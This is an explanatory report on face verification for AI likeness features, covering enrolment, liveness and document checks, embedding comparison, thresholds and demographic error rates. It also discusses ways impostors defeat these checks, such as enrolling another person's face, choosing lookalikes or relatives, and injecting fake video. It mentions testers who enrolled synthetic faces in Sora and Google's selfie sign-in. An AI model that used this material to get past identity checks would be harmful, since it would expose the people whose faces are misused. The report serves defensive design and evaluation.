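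General models may also compare faces partly by recognising them. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick out a given person from four faces. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, succeeded 84% of the time with celebrities it could name and 66% of the time with computer-generated strangers. A model that can name the person in both pictures can match the names instead of the faces. This supports the case for refusal better than the abstract argument does, because matching faces in such a model partly depends on recognising them. It also means that tests on photos of well-known people may overstate how well a model would do with Ruth. The dependence isn't permanent, since models trained directly on matching tasks in the same study improved without relying on names.

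None of these studies tested the commercial models of late 2026, and the open models have improved quickly. Poor accuracy may therefore stop being a good reason to keep the matcher separate, but control over the reference will still be one. As general models get better at comparing faces, Dan's 300 portraits also become easier to search, so it matters more that assistants keep refusing to compare two arbitrary pictures of strangers.

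### If the enrolled face belongs to someone else

All of these limits work only if the reference shows the account holder. If Dan has fraudulently enrolled Ruth's face as his own, he can use the fixed reference to find pictures of her. He can submit every picture from a wedding photographer's website, ask "is this me?" each time, and keep the ones that get a yes. He can then ask the assistant to animate any of them.

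Only the limit on attempts restricts him. At five a day, he could check 1,825 pictures in a year. A cap on failures would stop him sooner, because most of the pictures won't show Ruth, but it would also hinder Ruth if she wanted to find herself in a box of old group photographs. How separate a self-check is from identification therefore depends on enrolment. Dan can still check only pictures he has already found, but he wouldn't have to find any if the provider searched its own collection for him.

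### YouTube's scan of every new upload

YouTube, which Google owns, does search new uploads to its own site for the faces of enrolled users. Its likeness detection shows those users videos in which AI appears to have altered or generated their likeness. To enrol, a user must provide a government ID and a short selfie video. The system makes a template from the selfie video and the user's own uploads, then scans each new video once. According to Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, it doesn't scan older videos.

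The system has to examine every face in a video to find the enrolled people. YouTube acknowledges that it scans other people's faces, including children's, and says it immediately discards the data for any face that doesn't match an enrolled user. It answers "No" to the question of whether it performs facial recognition on everyone in its videos, saying that the system can't identify anyone who hasn't signed up.

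For enrolled people, this is identification. If several people have enrolled through one channel, the system displays the person's legal name next to each video. What the system computes and can reveal stays the same even if the process is described as a long series of verifications ("Is this Ruth? Is this Dan?").

For people who haven't enrolled, the answer depends on what "facial recognition" means. YouTube's "No" is right if the term means finding out who someone is, provided the system works as described. But if it means running a biometric comparison on someone's face, the answer is yes, and those people never agreed to it. YouTube relies on consent for enrolled users' data and on "legitimate interests" for the rest. The system can't name a passer-by only because YouTube holds no template of her. If she enrolled, the same scan would find her in the next upload. A self-check raises the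 same issue on a much smaller scale when Ruth's portrait has a friend in the background.

The set of enrolled people could also grow very large. In May 2026 YouTube began opening the tool to virtually any eligible user over 18, as Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported. If a million people enrolled and the system used a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, each stranger's face would produce about 100 false matches. A scan of this size therefore needs a far stricter threshold than a login check, or some other way to filter the results.

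Fraudulent enrolment would be more serious here than in a self-check. YouTube warns that the tool may show users real footage of themselves as well as AI-generated videos. If Dan enrolled Ruth's face, YouTube could lead him to a genuine video of her that a friend had just uploaded. YouTube cites preventing fraud and abuse as a reason for requiring a government ID, and this risk makes the requirement easier to justify than it would be for a simple photo edit.

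By March 2026, creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos it found, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. A YouTube executive told Axios that most of the videos found were "fairly benign" or even good for the creators' business.

### When a collection of faces gets a new purpose

Even if a system keeps checking and searching separate at launch, the provider or somebody else may later use the faces it has collected for another purpose. Driver's licence photos are a well-documented example. People have them taken to prove that they may drive. Argueta and colleagues describe how American police now commonly search them, along with booking photos, for faces from surveillance video.

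They also recount the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. A search with a face from surveillance video returned an old booking photo of her. The line-up instead used an old driver's licence photo, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. The case was dismissed. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect they found through face recognition unless they have other evidence.

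An outsider can also change what a collection of photos is used for. The payment app Venmo used to publish a live feed of its users' payments, with names and photos. According to Understanding AI, Clearview repeatedly loaded the feed and added the faces to its search engine. Venmo closed the feed in 2021, after Clearview had collected the photos.

Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built face search technology and "withheld it". Facebook shut down its face recognition feature in 2021. These examples weaken the claim that a provider with a face-matching tool will inevitably use it to identify strangers, though both decisions were voluntary and later management could reverse them.

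YouTube's own changes have been milder, since they still concern the use of an enrolled person's likeness. At first, a match led only to a review and perhaps a request for removal. Rijo reports that since August 2026 it can also lead to a claim that blocks the video completely. Uploaders can dispute the claim, for example if they had explicit consent or the claimed content doesn't appear in the video. Axios reports that YouTube has also considered letting people earn money from videos that use their likeness.

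In May 2026, Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes* reported concern that Google's general privacy policies could allow it to train AI models on creators' biometric data. The company replied that it didn't train its algorithms on the data it collected for likeness protection. However, enrolled users can choose to let YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve its detection models.

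In September YouTube added voice to the scan to make its matches more accurate, Macdonald (2026) reported in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. Users who had enrolled a few months earlier to protect their faces may already have agreed to this. When the tool still searched only for faces, YouTube asked in its enrolment terms for consent to process the audio in users' videos too, and warned that it might later request a voice sample.

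## Enrolling the user: live selfies, identity documents and liveness checks

The limits on a self-check protect Ruth only if the system has recorded her face under her own account and no other. The provider has to establish this at enrolment, which takes up to five steps: a guided recording, a quality check, a liveness check, sometimes a comparison with an identity document, and binding the result to the account.

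### From a recording to a reference

Ruth starts by signing in and opening the camera. In YouTube's apps, she records her face and voice in what the company calls a "live selfie". The app prompts her to perform an action, and then she brings her face back to the centre of the screen. For a Gemini avatar, she starts on a computer and scans a code to record on her phone.

The system must then check that the recording is good enough to use. Google tells users to hold the phone at eye level, avoid light that is too dim or too bright, and keep their eyes, nose and mouth visible. It allows glasses, but not sunglasses, masks or hats. A blurred reference can spoil every later comparison, not just one request as a blurred portrait would. For an avatar, the system also uses the recording to generate the videos.

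The liveness check tests whether a real person is at the camera. A printed photo of Ruth can't turn its head on request, and an old video of her probably won't show the right movements in the right order. The system can check for a live voice by having the user read out random digits. Six digits can form a million different strings, so an existing recording is very unlikely to contain the right one. These prompts are much weaker against software that can produce a requested movement or phrase on the spot.

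An active liveness check asks the user to do something. A passive check only analyses the images, which is quicker and easier for the user. Some phones can also use depth sensors or infrared light.

After any document check, the system stores the recording, or a template computed from it, under the account Ruth has signed in to. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, which cover services that establish people's identities, also require the provider to obtain explicit consent and keep a record of it with the account. The provider must then notify the person, at an address or phone number it has validated, and explain what to do if they never took part. A company that makes avatars doesn't generally have to follow these rules, but they are a useful standard for comparison.

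### Binding a face to an account or to a name

Without a document, enrolment can support only the claim that the person now at the camera is the same person who enrolled. Google's selfie video, introduced in July 2026 to help people get back into their accounts, works this way. Google stores a short video and may compare it with a new one if the user later has trouble signing in, according to Khambholia's *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*. That comparison doesn't require the user's legal name, and neither does Ruth's request for a speaking portrait.

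When enrolment includes an identity document, such as a driving licence, the user claims to be the person named on it. The system has to check that the licence is genuine and that its photo matches the live face. A genuine licence adds evidence from before the session, because a licensing authority has already linked that face to that name. If Dan wants to enrol Ruth's face, he now needs a convincing document with her face on it as well. The document also gives investigators a name to follow up, although the name may be false.

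YouTube uses both kinds of binding. It requires government ID for likeness detection, because a false enrolment could help an impostor find new footage of the victim. Its instructions for making an avatar don't include an ID check. A false avatar doesn't reveal new footage, but it can still seriously harm the victim.

The document check is often the weakest part of this process. NIST allows automated systems to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones, but for the face comparison it allows a false match rate of only 1 in 10,000. The limits on accepted fraudulent documents and false matches aren't directly comparable, since the first concerns deliberate forgeries and the second concerns pairs of different people.

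In its first series of identity-check tests at its Maryland Test Facility, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave 12 document-checking systems 1,000 genuine state ID cards and 1,000 fakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that DHS hasn't published the detailed results, but that it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, a figure NIST adopted. DHS tested seven systems in the 2025 series, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Only one met the target for stopping fakes, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine cards. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* concludes that none of the seven was robust.

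Systems do better at comparing a selfie with the photo on the card. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that in 2025, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. In the earlier series, which recruited 1,633 volunteers, 55% of errors arose while extracting the face from the document, before any comparison. Impostors who shared their target's demographic group succeeded ten times as often as random impostors. That matters for people like Ruth, because someone who borrows a card will probably borrow it from a person who looks similar.

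A genuine document can also carry a misleading photo, such as a morph, which blends two people's faces so that either may match it. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes findings by NIST's Mei Ngan that the most accurate face recognition algorithms remain highly susceptible to morphs, and that leading developers have made little or no progress on this in seven years, even as their other errors fell sharply. Reading the cryptographically signed chip in a passport would reveal later changes to the data, but not a morph that the passport office had accepted.

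Requiring a document also excludes some people. NIST lists homeless people, disabled people, victims of identity theft and children among those who may need help from a trained "trusted referee" to complete the process. Arranging that help makes sense for access to public benefits but would be hard to justify for a birthday video. The provider would also have to handle everyone's identity documents as well as their faces.

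### Likenesses that come only from a live recording

OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, largely avoided having to check uploaded portraits. Users who wanted to appear in its generated videos made a short video-and-audio recording in the app. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), this recording both verified the user's identity and captured their likeness. Users could then put that likeness, which OpenAI first called a cameo and later a character, into any scene they described.

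If Ruth had used Sora, it would already have had her likeness from her own recording, so she could have used it without the system scoring how closely an uploaded picture matched her. Dan couldn't simply have uploaded her portrait from his account, because OpenAI restricted uploads of photorealistic people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) adds that the company blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through the cameo feature. It also didn't let users generate new videos from existing ones.

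The provider has to enforce these restrictions on every method of adding a likeness. In October 2025, OpenAI began letting users create cameos of pets, drawings, objects and invented characters from a few seconds of uploaded video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*. To keep the original protection, the system then had to distinguish invented people from real people whom users described as invented.

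After recording a cameo, users decided who else could use it and could withdraw access. They could also see every video that included it, even other people's unpublished drafts, and remove any they disliked. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the interface for other companies' software. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promised to permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

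Google's avatars follow a similar design. YouTube offers them to channel owners aged 18 or over, and only the owner can use the avatar to create original videos. Someone who has recorded an avatar in the YouTube app can also use it in YouTube Create, its separate editing app. In Gemini, users refer to their avatar in a prompt by their Google username, so a user called Ruth can ask for a video of herself singing with an orchestra without attaching a picture.

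The live recording doesn't help Ruth animate a photo of herself at 20, restore the picture on an old staff card, or dub a speech she filmed last year into another language, because it shows her present face and voice rather than the photo or footage she wants to change. Someone who has lost their voice to illness can't record how they used to sound. Every friend in a group photograph would have to enrol separately, and a relative who has died cannot enrol.

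In March 2026, OpenAI met some of these needs by allowing photos of real people on the user's attestation. It restricted what users could make from these photos more tightly than what they could make with characters, and restricted pictures of children more tightly still. The tighter limits were a sensible way to handle weaker evidence, but the change meant that a likeness no longer had to come from the person's own recording.

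Google also lets users start from a photo. YouTube's *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features* describes one tool that turns a photo into a video and another, "Make me move", that animates "a photo of yourself" to follow the movements in a reference clip. The careful recording of an avatar therefore doesn't cover every way of animating a person on YouTube. A provider that wants the protection of live capture has to block these other methods or add a different check to them.

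### How testers measure a liveness check

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, concerns presentation attacks, in which somebody shows a camera or other sensor a false or altered characteristic to defeat the system. A printed photo and a silicone mask are common examples. Testers use two error rates, which Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, explain in terms of security and convenience:

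- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system mistakes for a genuine user.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it mistakes for an attack.

Testers calculate the success rate of attacks separately for each type of fake, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a system stops all of 1,000 printed photos but misses 50 of 100 masks, its overall error rate is about 4.5%, but an attacker with a mask has a 50% chance of getting through. If the provider requires stronger evidence of a live person, fewer attacks succeed but more genuine users have to try again.

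For remote checks, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostor attacks succeed. This limit applies to the whole system, so an attack succeeds only if it passes both the face comparison and the liveness check. If Dan had a 7% chance on each try and his tries were independent, he would have a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a fake that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Still, the 7% limit makes sense only if the number of attempts is also limited.

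### What independent tests have found

In 2023, Ngan and colleagues at NIST ran the largest public test of passive checks so far. They tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 21,000 genuine samples and 20,000 attacks, most of them still images. The table shows the best result for each type of impersonation attack. No single algorithm achieved all of these results.

| Attack | Attacks missed when the system rejects 1% of genuine images | Genuine images rejected when the system misses 1% of attacks |
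|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or picture on a screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |

NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well. For the hardest type, the best algorithm rejected a fifth of genuine images when set to stop 99% of attacks. Many algorithms made fewer errors with video than with a single frame, and the combined scores of four good algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. Ngan and colleagues saw no obvious pattern across the algorithms of one race or sex facing more false alarms, though this wasn't the main purpose of their test.

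DHS has tested active checks too. In its first series, 660 people tried six active and 15 passive systems, and testers made more than 1,200 attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used screens or printouts, but one missed 88%. Results also varied by phone model.

The median active system accepted genuine users 85% of the time and the worst only 41%, whereas the median passive system made no errors with them. Active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. If each attempt were independent, fewer than 1% of the older users would still be locked out after three tries, but someone who can't follow the prompts, or whose phone has a poor camera, may fail every time.

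In the 2025 series, DHS assessed six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive ones were accurate enough with genuine users, but only one met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. Three active systems met that standard. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes liveness checks as better than document checks but far worse than face matching. The table compares three of the stronger systems, whose makers have identified themselves.

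| System | Type | Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |

Paravision's result suggests that a check can be both secure and easy to use. Its software took 2.3 seconds to run, while a complete session with Idemia's took 23 seconds on average. However, Identy.io's press release, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), points out that passive systems analysed samples that testers had already collected, while active ones had to guide real people through the whole recording. The active figures therefore include capture failures that a passive system might also suffer in ordinary use.

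The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found that the government's own liveness check accepted every genuine submission from 148 volunteers, both Māori and non-Māori. That is a good result, but the test was small. If each volunteer counts once, the true error rate could still be up to about 2%.

These error rates are all for fakes shown to a camera. An attacker may instead insert false video between the camera and the provider's server, which testers call an injection attack. NIST requires providers to look for signs that the video came from a genuine camera and to analyse it for forgery. It says liveness checks give some protection but can't deal with every case. In April 2025, ISO/IEC began circulating a first working draft of a separate standard for detecting injected biometric data.

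Software that looks for generated faces is another defence, but detection systems perform much worse in real use than in academic tests. NIST's *GenAI*, the page for the agency's 2026 deepfake evaluation, cites a 45–50% fall in performance.

Testers at Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection tools and so has a commercial interest in such results, reported enrolling synthetic faces with Sora in 2025 (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*). OpenAI responded that it was continually strengthening Sora's protections. Reality Defender's testers also reported enrolling synthetic faces with Google's selfie video after it launched in July 2026. That test consisted of two attempts on an account the company owned, and it didn't show that anyone could take over another person's account.

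### When the system has enrolled the wrong face

A small error rate at enrolment can still affect many people. If a million people enrolled, 1,000 of them impostors, a system with the error rates DHS measured for Idemia would accept about 33 impostors and turn away about 48,000 genuine users on their first attempt. The provider would hear far more from the genuine users, which might tempt it to loosen the check. But a genuine user can usually try again in better light, while a false reference stays in place until somebody notices it. That is a good reason to be stricter at enrolment than at later checks.

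If Dan is one of the 33 and has enrolled Ruth's face, every later match confirms the wrong person. Asking him for a new selfie each time would make him do some extra work, but if he got past the liveness check once, he may be able to do it again.

Dan would also gain the controls over Ruth's face that are meant to protect her. On a service like Sora, the account holder sees every draft and decides who may use the likeness. A notice of enrolment would go to Dan's email address. Binding the enrolment to a named document could help, because if he enrolled in Ruth's name, the provider might have validated an address that belongs to her, and the notice would then reach her.

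A provider could also search its existing references for each new face and flag any match with another account. NIST allows such searches if no more than 1 in 1,000 wrongly returns another person. It requires a manual review before the provider refuses someone because of a match, since the two accounts may belong to twins. The search would catch Dan only if Ruth had enrolled first. If he had enrolled before her, the system would flag Ruth as the duplicate, and she would have to persuade a reviewer that the face was hers. The provider would also have to compare each new user's face with those of all existing users, which is the kind of identification that a self-check can otherwise avoid.

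## Comparing a picture with the enrolled face, and how often it errs

Suppose Ruth has enrolled properly and her account holds a good recording of her face. When she uploads the portrait she wants to animate, the matcher compares it with that recording in several steps.

### From a portrait to a score

A detector first looks for faces in the picture and locates landmarks on each one, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. If it finds no face, the check ends. Otherwise, the software aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that the eyes are always in roughly the same place. This reduces the effect of the tilt of Ruth's head on the comparison. The crop is often only about 112 pixels square, which saves time but loses fine detail of the skin.

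A neural network then turns the crop into an embedding. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of slides by the NIST researchers Grother, Ngan and Watson, points out that no standard governs what the numbers in an embedding mean. Each developer trains its own network, so one company's matcher can't read another's templates. A provider that changes its matcher has to recompute every template from the original recordings or, if it has deleted those, ask its users to enrol again.

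Many matchers compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle θ between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

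Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Let Ruth's reference be (2, 1, 2), which has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and let her portrait be (3, 6, 2), which has length 7. Then a · b is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16, and the score is 16 / (3 × 7) = 0.76. The table adds pictures of two other people, whose embeddings also have length 7.

| Picture | Embedding | a · b | Score | Angle |
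|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's portrait | (3, 6, 2) | 16 | 0.76 | 40° |
| Ruth's sister | (6, −3, 2) | 13 | 0.62 | 52° |
| Dan | (6, −2, −3) | 4 | 0.19 | 79° |

With a threshold of 0.60, Ruth's portrait matches and Dan's picture doesn't, but her sister's just gets through.

The meaning of a score of 0.76 depends on the algorithm that produced it, because algorithms use different scales. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that the portrait shows Ruth, so an assistant that told her it was "a 76% match" would mislead her. Grother and colleagues compared two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, with several algorithms. One from Idemia gave a score of 7,438.78 and one from Paravision gave 0.383. Both were strong matches, because fewer than five in 10 million pairs of different people would score as high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's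 score but was a failed match, because about two in 1,000 pairs of different people would reach it.

### How the network learns to tell people apart

About 50 years ago, the first fully automatic face recognition system compared the positions of landmarks such as the corner of the mouth. Modern networks learn which features to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes the simplest form of training. A developer shows the network two photos and adjusts its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to raise the score if the photos show the same person and lower it if they don't. One common training set, MS-Celeb-1M, has ten million images of about 100,000 public figures. Ruth doesn't need to be among them, because the features the network learns also distinguish people outside the training set.

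Another way to train is to give each person in the training set a "centre", a direction for their photos to cluster around. The network has to place each photo closer to its own person's centre than to anyone else's, but the photo can meet this rule by being only slightly closer. That may be enough to sort the people in the training set, but a matcher needs clear gaps between people to judge those it wasn't trained on.

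Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed adding a fixed angle, the margin m, to the angle between a photo and its own centre during training. The quantity that training tries to reduce for each photo is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ₁ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ₁ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where θ₁ is the angle to the correct centre, the sum runs over the angles θⱼ to everybody else's centres, and s is a constant that sharpens the differences.

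Suppose a photo lies 40° from its own centre and 60° from the nearest other one. Without a margin, the photo is already classified correctly. With a margin of 0.5 radians, or about 29°, the formula treats it as 69° from its own centre, so training keeps pulling it closer. SphereFace, an earlier method, multiplied the angle instead of adding to it. Deng's version is easier to interpret because the margin corresponds exactly to a distance along the surface of a sphere. AdaFace, a later refinement, varies the margin with image quality.

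### What moving the threshold does

Training can't make every picture of Ruth score well. Suppose ten pictures of her score 0.82, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55 and 0.48. Of ten pictures of other people, one scores 0.62, another 0.52 and the rest below 0.45. The provider can then choose among these results:

| Threshold | Pictures of Ruth rejected | Pictures of others accepted |
|---|---|---|
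| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

No threshold gets all 20 right, because some pictures of Ruth score lower than some pictures of other people. For the same reason, a claim that a matcher is "99.5% accurate" means little unless the seller also gives the false match rate used in the test.

A better matcher can reduce both errors by moving the two groups of scores further apart. In 2017, an algorithm from Rank One Computing missed 28% of genuine pairs in NIST's tests at a false match rate of one in a million. By 2023, the company's newest algorithm missed less than 0.2% at the same false match rate.

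NIST's one-to-one test now covers more than 350 algorithms. In the March 2026 results, reported in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a new algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th at comparing border photos. It failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person, at a false match rate of one in a million. The Federation of American Scientists puts the error rate in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions.

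These results come from stored photographs taken by officials or at border posts. Some are poor webcam shots, but the person usually faced the camera on purpose. Ruth's upload might be a holiday photo of someone in sunglasses. On the difficult web photos and video frames mentioned earlier, AdaFace missed 6% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a much easier threshold than one in a million. A provider shouldn't assume that NIST's best figures will hold for whatever its users upload.

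### NIST's error limits

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) limit services that establish people's identities to a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of 1 in 100. Providers must have independent testers check their algorithms periodically, assess them in conditions similar to actual use, and publish the results.

The volume on logging in sets the same limit on false matches but only recommends that false non-matches stay below 5%. That limit used to be 1 in 1,000. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST tightened it both because the technology had improved and to align with other standards.

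Even when a matcher meets these limits, NIST doesn't accept a face alone as a login. The user must also have a physical authenticator, such as a security key, and the service must offer an alternative to biometrics. Faces aren't secret, and NIST warns that the false match rate doesn't account for deliberate impersonation.

### What the error rates mean for a million requests

Suppose a provider's matcher only just meets the limits for identity checks. A million users upload a picture with the words "this is me", and 5% of them are impostors who have enrolled their own faces but upload a picture of somebody else. The matcher accepts about 5 of the 50,000 impostors (50,000 × 0.0001) and rejects 9,500 of the 950,000 honest users (950,000 × 0.01).

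The number of honest users refused depends heavily on the kind of pictures they upload. The table shows the same million requests with different error rates.

| Assumed error rates | Impostors who pass | Honest users refused |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's limits: 1 in 10,000 and 1% | 5 | 9,500 |
| Leading algorithms of 2021–2022 on police mugshots: 1 in 10,000 and 0.21% | 5 | about 2,000 |
| AdaFace on difficult web images: 1 in 10,000 and 6% | 5 | 57,000 |
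| AdaFace on the same images, stricter threshold: one in a million and 27% | 0.05 | 256,500 |
| Impostors choose lookalikes or relatives, and 1% pass | 500 | 9,500 |

In the fourth case, the provider refuses nearly 200,000 more honest users than in the third to keep out about five more impostors, which would be hard to justify for birthday videos.

A refusal is also weaker evidence of fraud than it may seem. At NIST's limits, 16% of the users refused are honest. If impostors made up only 0.1% of requests, 91% of those refused by the same matcher would be honest. A provider that suspended accounts after one failed match would then punish ten honest users for every impostor.

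If a phone fails to recognise its owner, she can look at it again from a slightly different angle, but if Ruth resubmits the same portrait, the matcher will normally give it the same score. She could record a fresh reference or choose another picture, though a different picture won't help if she wants to animate this one. The 9,500 and the false non-match rate also leave out honest users whose pictures never reach the comparison. If the detector found no usable face in 2% of honest uploads, it would turn away another 19,000 people.

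### Why impostors who choose their target do better

The last row of the table is for impostors who don't choose faces at random. Most published false match rates instead come from comparing pictures of randomly paired people who made no effort to resemble each other, which the standards call "zero-effort" impostor attempts. Many of these pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a young man from Poland and an elderly woman from Kenya, and they lower the average rate.

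The effect can be large. Suppose a test population is divided into 50 equal groups by sex, age band and region of birth. Two people picked at random then have about a 1 in 50 chance of being in the same group. If all the false matches came from pairs within a group, an average false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a rate of 1 in 200 within groups. Of 50,000 impostors who each chose a victim from their own group, 250 would pass instead of 5. In practice some false matches occur between groups, so the effect would be smaller. In the DHS document tests, sharing the target's demographic group raised an impostor's chance of success tenfold. At that ratio, about 50 of the 50,000 would pass.

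Dan can't easily exploit this if he specifically wants Ruth's face, because he looks nothing like her. Someone who wants any convincing face for a scam could search for a person who resembles him. Relatives don't have to search, because they may already look enough alike. When NIST's Mei Ngan supplied pictures of herself and her sister, algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both declared a match, with scores that fewer than one in a million random pairs would reach.

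Twins are the hardest case. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Some were high-quality portraits taken at Twins Days festivals, and others came from US travel and immigration records. For each algorithm, they set the threshold to give a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on mugshots of unrelated people of the same sex. The table shows the results on the festival portraits for five accurate algorithms from 2021 and 2022.

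| People compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex (mugshots) | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3–16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | over 99% |

Some of the few identical twins who didn't match were wearing hats or had differently shaped faces. Scores fell somewhat in older age groups, but mostly stayed above the threshold. Raising the threshold far enough to separate twins would reject so many pairs of pictures of the same person that the matcher would be useless. Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots did no better on twins. A handful of algorithms did tell identical twins apart, but they also failed to match two pictures of one person.

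Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that skin texture might help, since a method patented in the 2000s could use it to tell twins apart. The method needs at least 120 pixels between the eyes, but many networks shrink the picture before processing it. The FBI is testing newer algorithms on identical twins, according to Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next gen AI biometrics through long term twins research*.

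Identical twins could account for the assumed 1%. If one impostor in 100 were the identical twin of the person in the picture, about 500 impostors would get through for that reason alone. That share is probably too high for a service with a million users, but close relatives may have more reason than strangers to misuse a face.

### Errors by age, sex, skin tone and region of birth

NIST measures the two kinds of error separately because they have different causes. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, chosen to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, and then compares the false match rates across the groups.

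The fixed threshold matters because resetting it for each group until all had the same false match rate would hide the differences testers were looking for. Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar* reported that Patrick Grother of NIST made this criticism of the usual method in 2021.

According to Grother and colleagues, an algorithm's false match rate in one demographic group can be 1,000 times its rate in another. Rates are generally higher for women, elderly people and people from East Asia, South Asia and Africa, and highest for groups such as elderly Asian women. Some algorithms developed in China have their lowest rates for East Asians, which suggests that training data is part of the cause of these differences. False matches occur even with excellent photographs.

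False non-match rates vary less. NIST measures them by comparing medium-quality airport photos with good reference portraits. For one competitive American algorithm, the rate ranged from 0.16% to 0.54% depending on the traveller's region of birth. A self-check with the same rates would refuse 160 of every 100,000 honest users from one region and 540 from another.

Poor photography explains much of this gap. Dark skin reflects less light, so a badly adjusted camera can leave a face underexposed and lose the detail the matcher needs. A camera set at the wrong height for very tall or short people can also cause errors. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that researchers still don't know how far skin tone, rather than facial structure, accounts for differences in performance. A provider can improve the photography at enrolment by guiding the user and rejecting dark recordings, but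 it can't change the lighting in a portrait of Ruth taken ten years ago.

In a self-check, false non-matches will affect more people than false matches, because most users are honest. Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier, brought a discrimination claim over such a check. Couriers had to take a live selfie, which Microsoft's software compared with their profile picture. Uber said it had robust human review so that software alone wouldn't decide someone's livelihood. A false match rate that is too high for one group harms the people pictured, because someone else can more easily pass off their pictures as her own.

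NIST's guidelines address these differences with two rules. For identity checks, no group's error rate may be more than 25% higher than the rate for the whole population. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, for example, no group's may exceed 0.75%. For logging in, each group must meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 false matches. In both cases, the guidelines require one fixed threshold for everyone. An algorithm whose false match rates vary a thousandfold between groups could meet the second rule if the provider set the threshold for the worst-affected group, but it would then reject more genuine users in every group. It couldn't meet the 25% rule by moving the threshold, because that shifts every group's error rate together.

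### Childhood photos

Ageing lowers the score between two pictures of the same person, but adults can change a good deal before a modern matcher fails. Grother and colleagues enrolled a 2004 portrait of one adult among 12 million other people. The best algorithms still ranked that person first, with a high score, when given photos from as late as 2021, including some in shadow or from an awkward angle.

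Children's faces change much faster. According to the slides, face recognition often fails when it compares someone at about 12 with the same person at 22, but rarely when the ages are 22 and 32. In a search among 1.6 million travellers, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males in what appears to be the youngest group tested, after a gap of ten years. It did best with people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. A one-to-one check is easier than a search of that size, so fewer teenagers would fail it.

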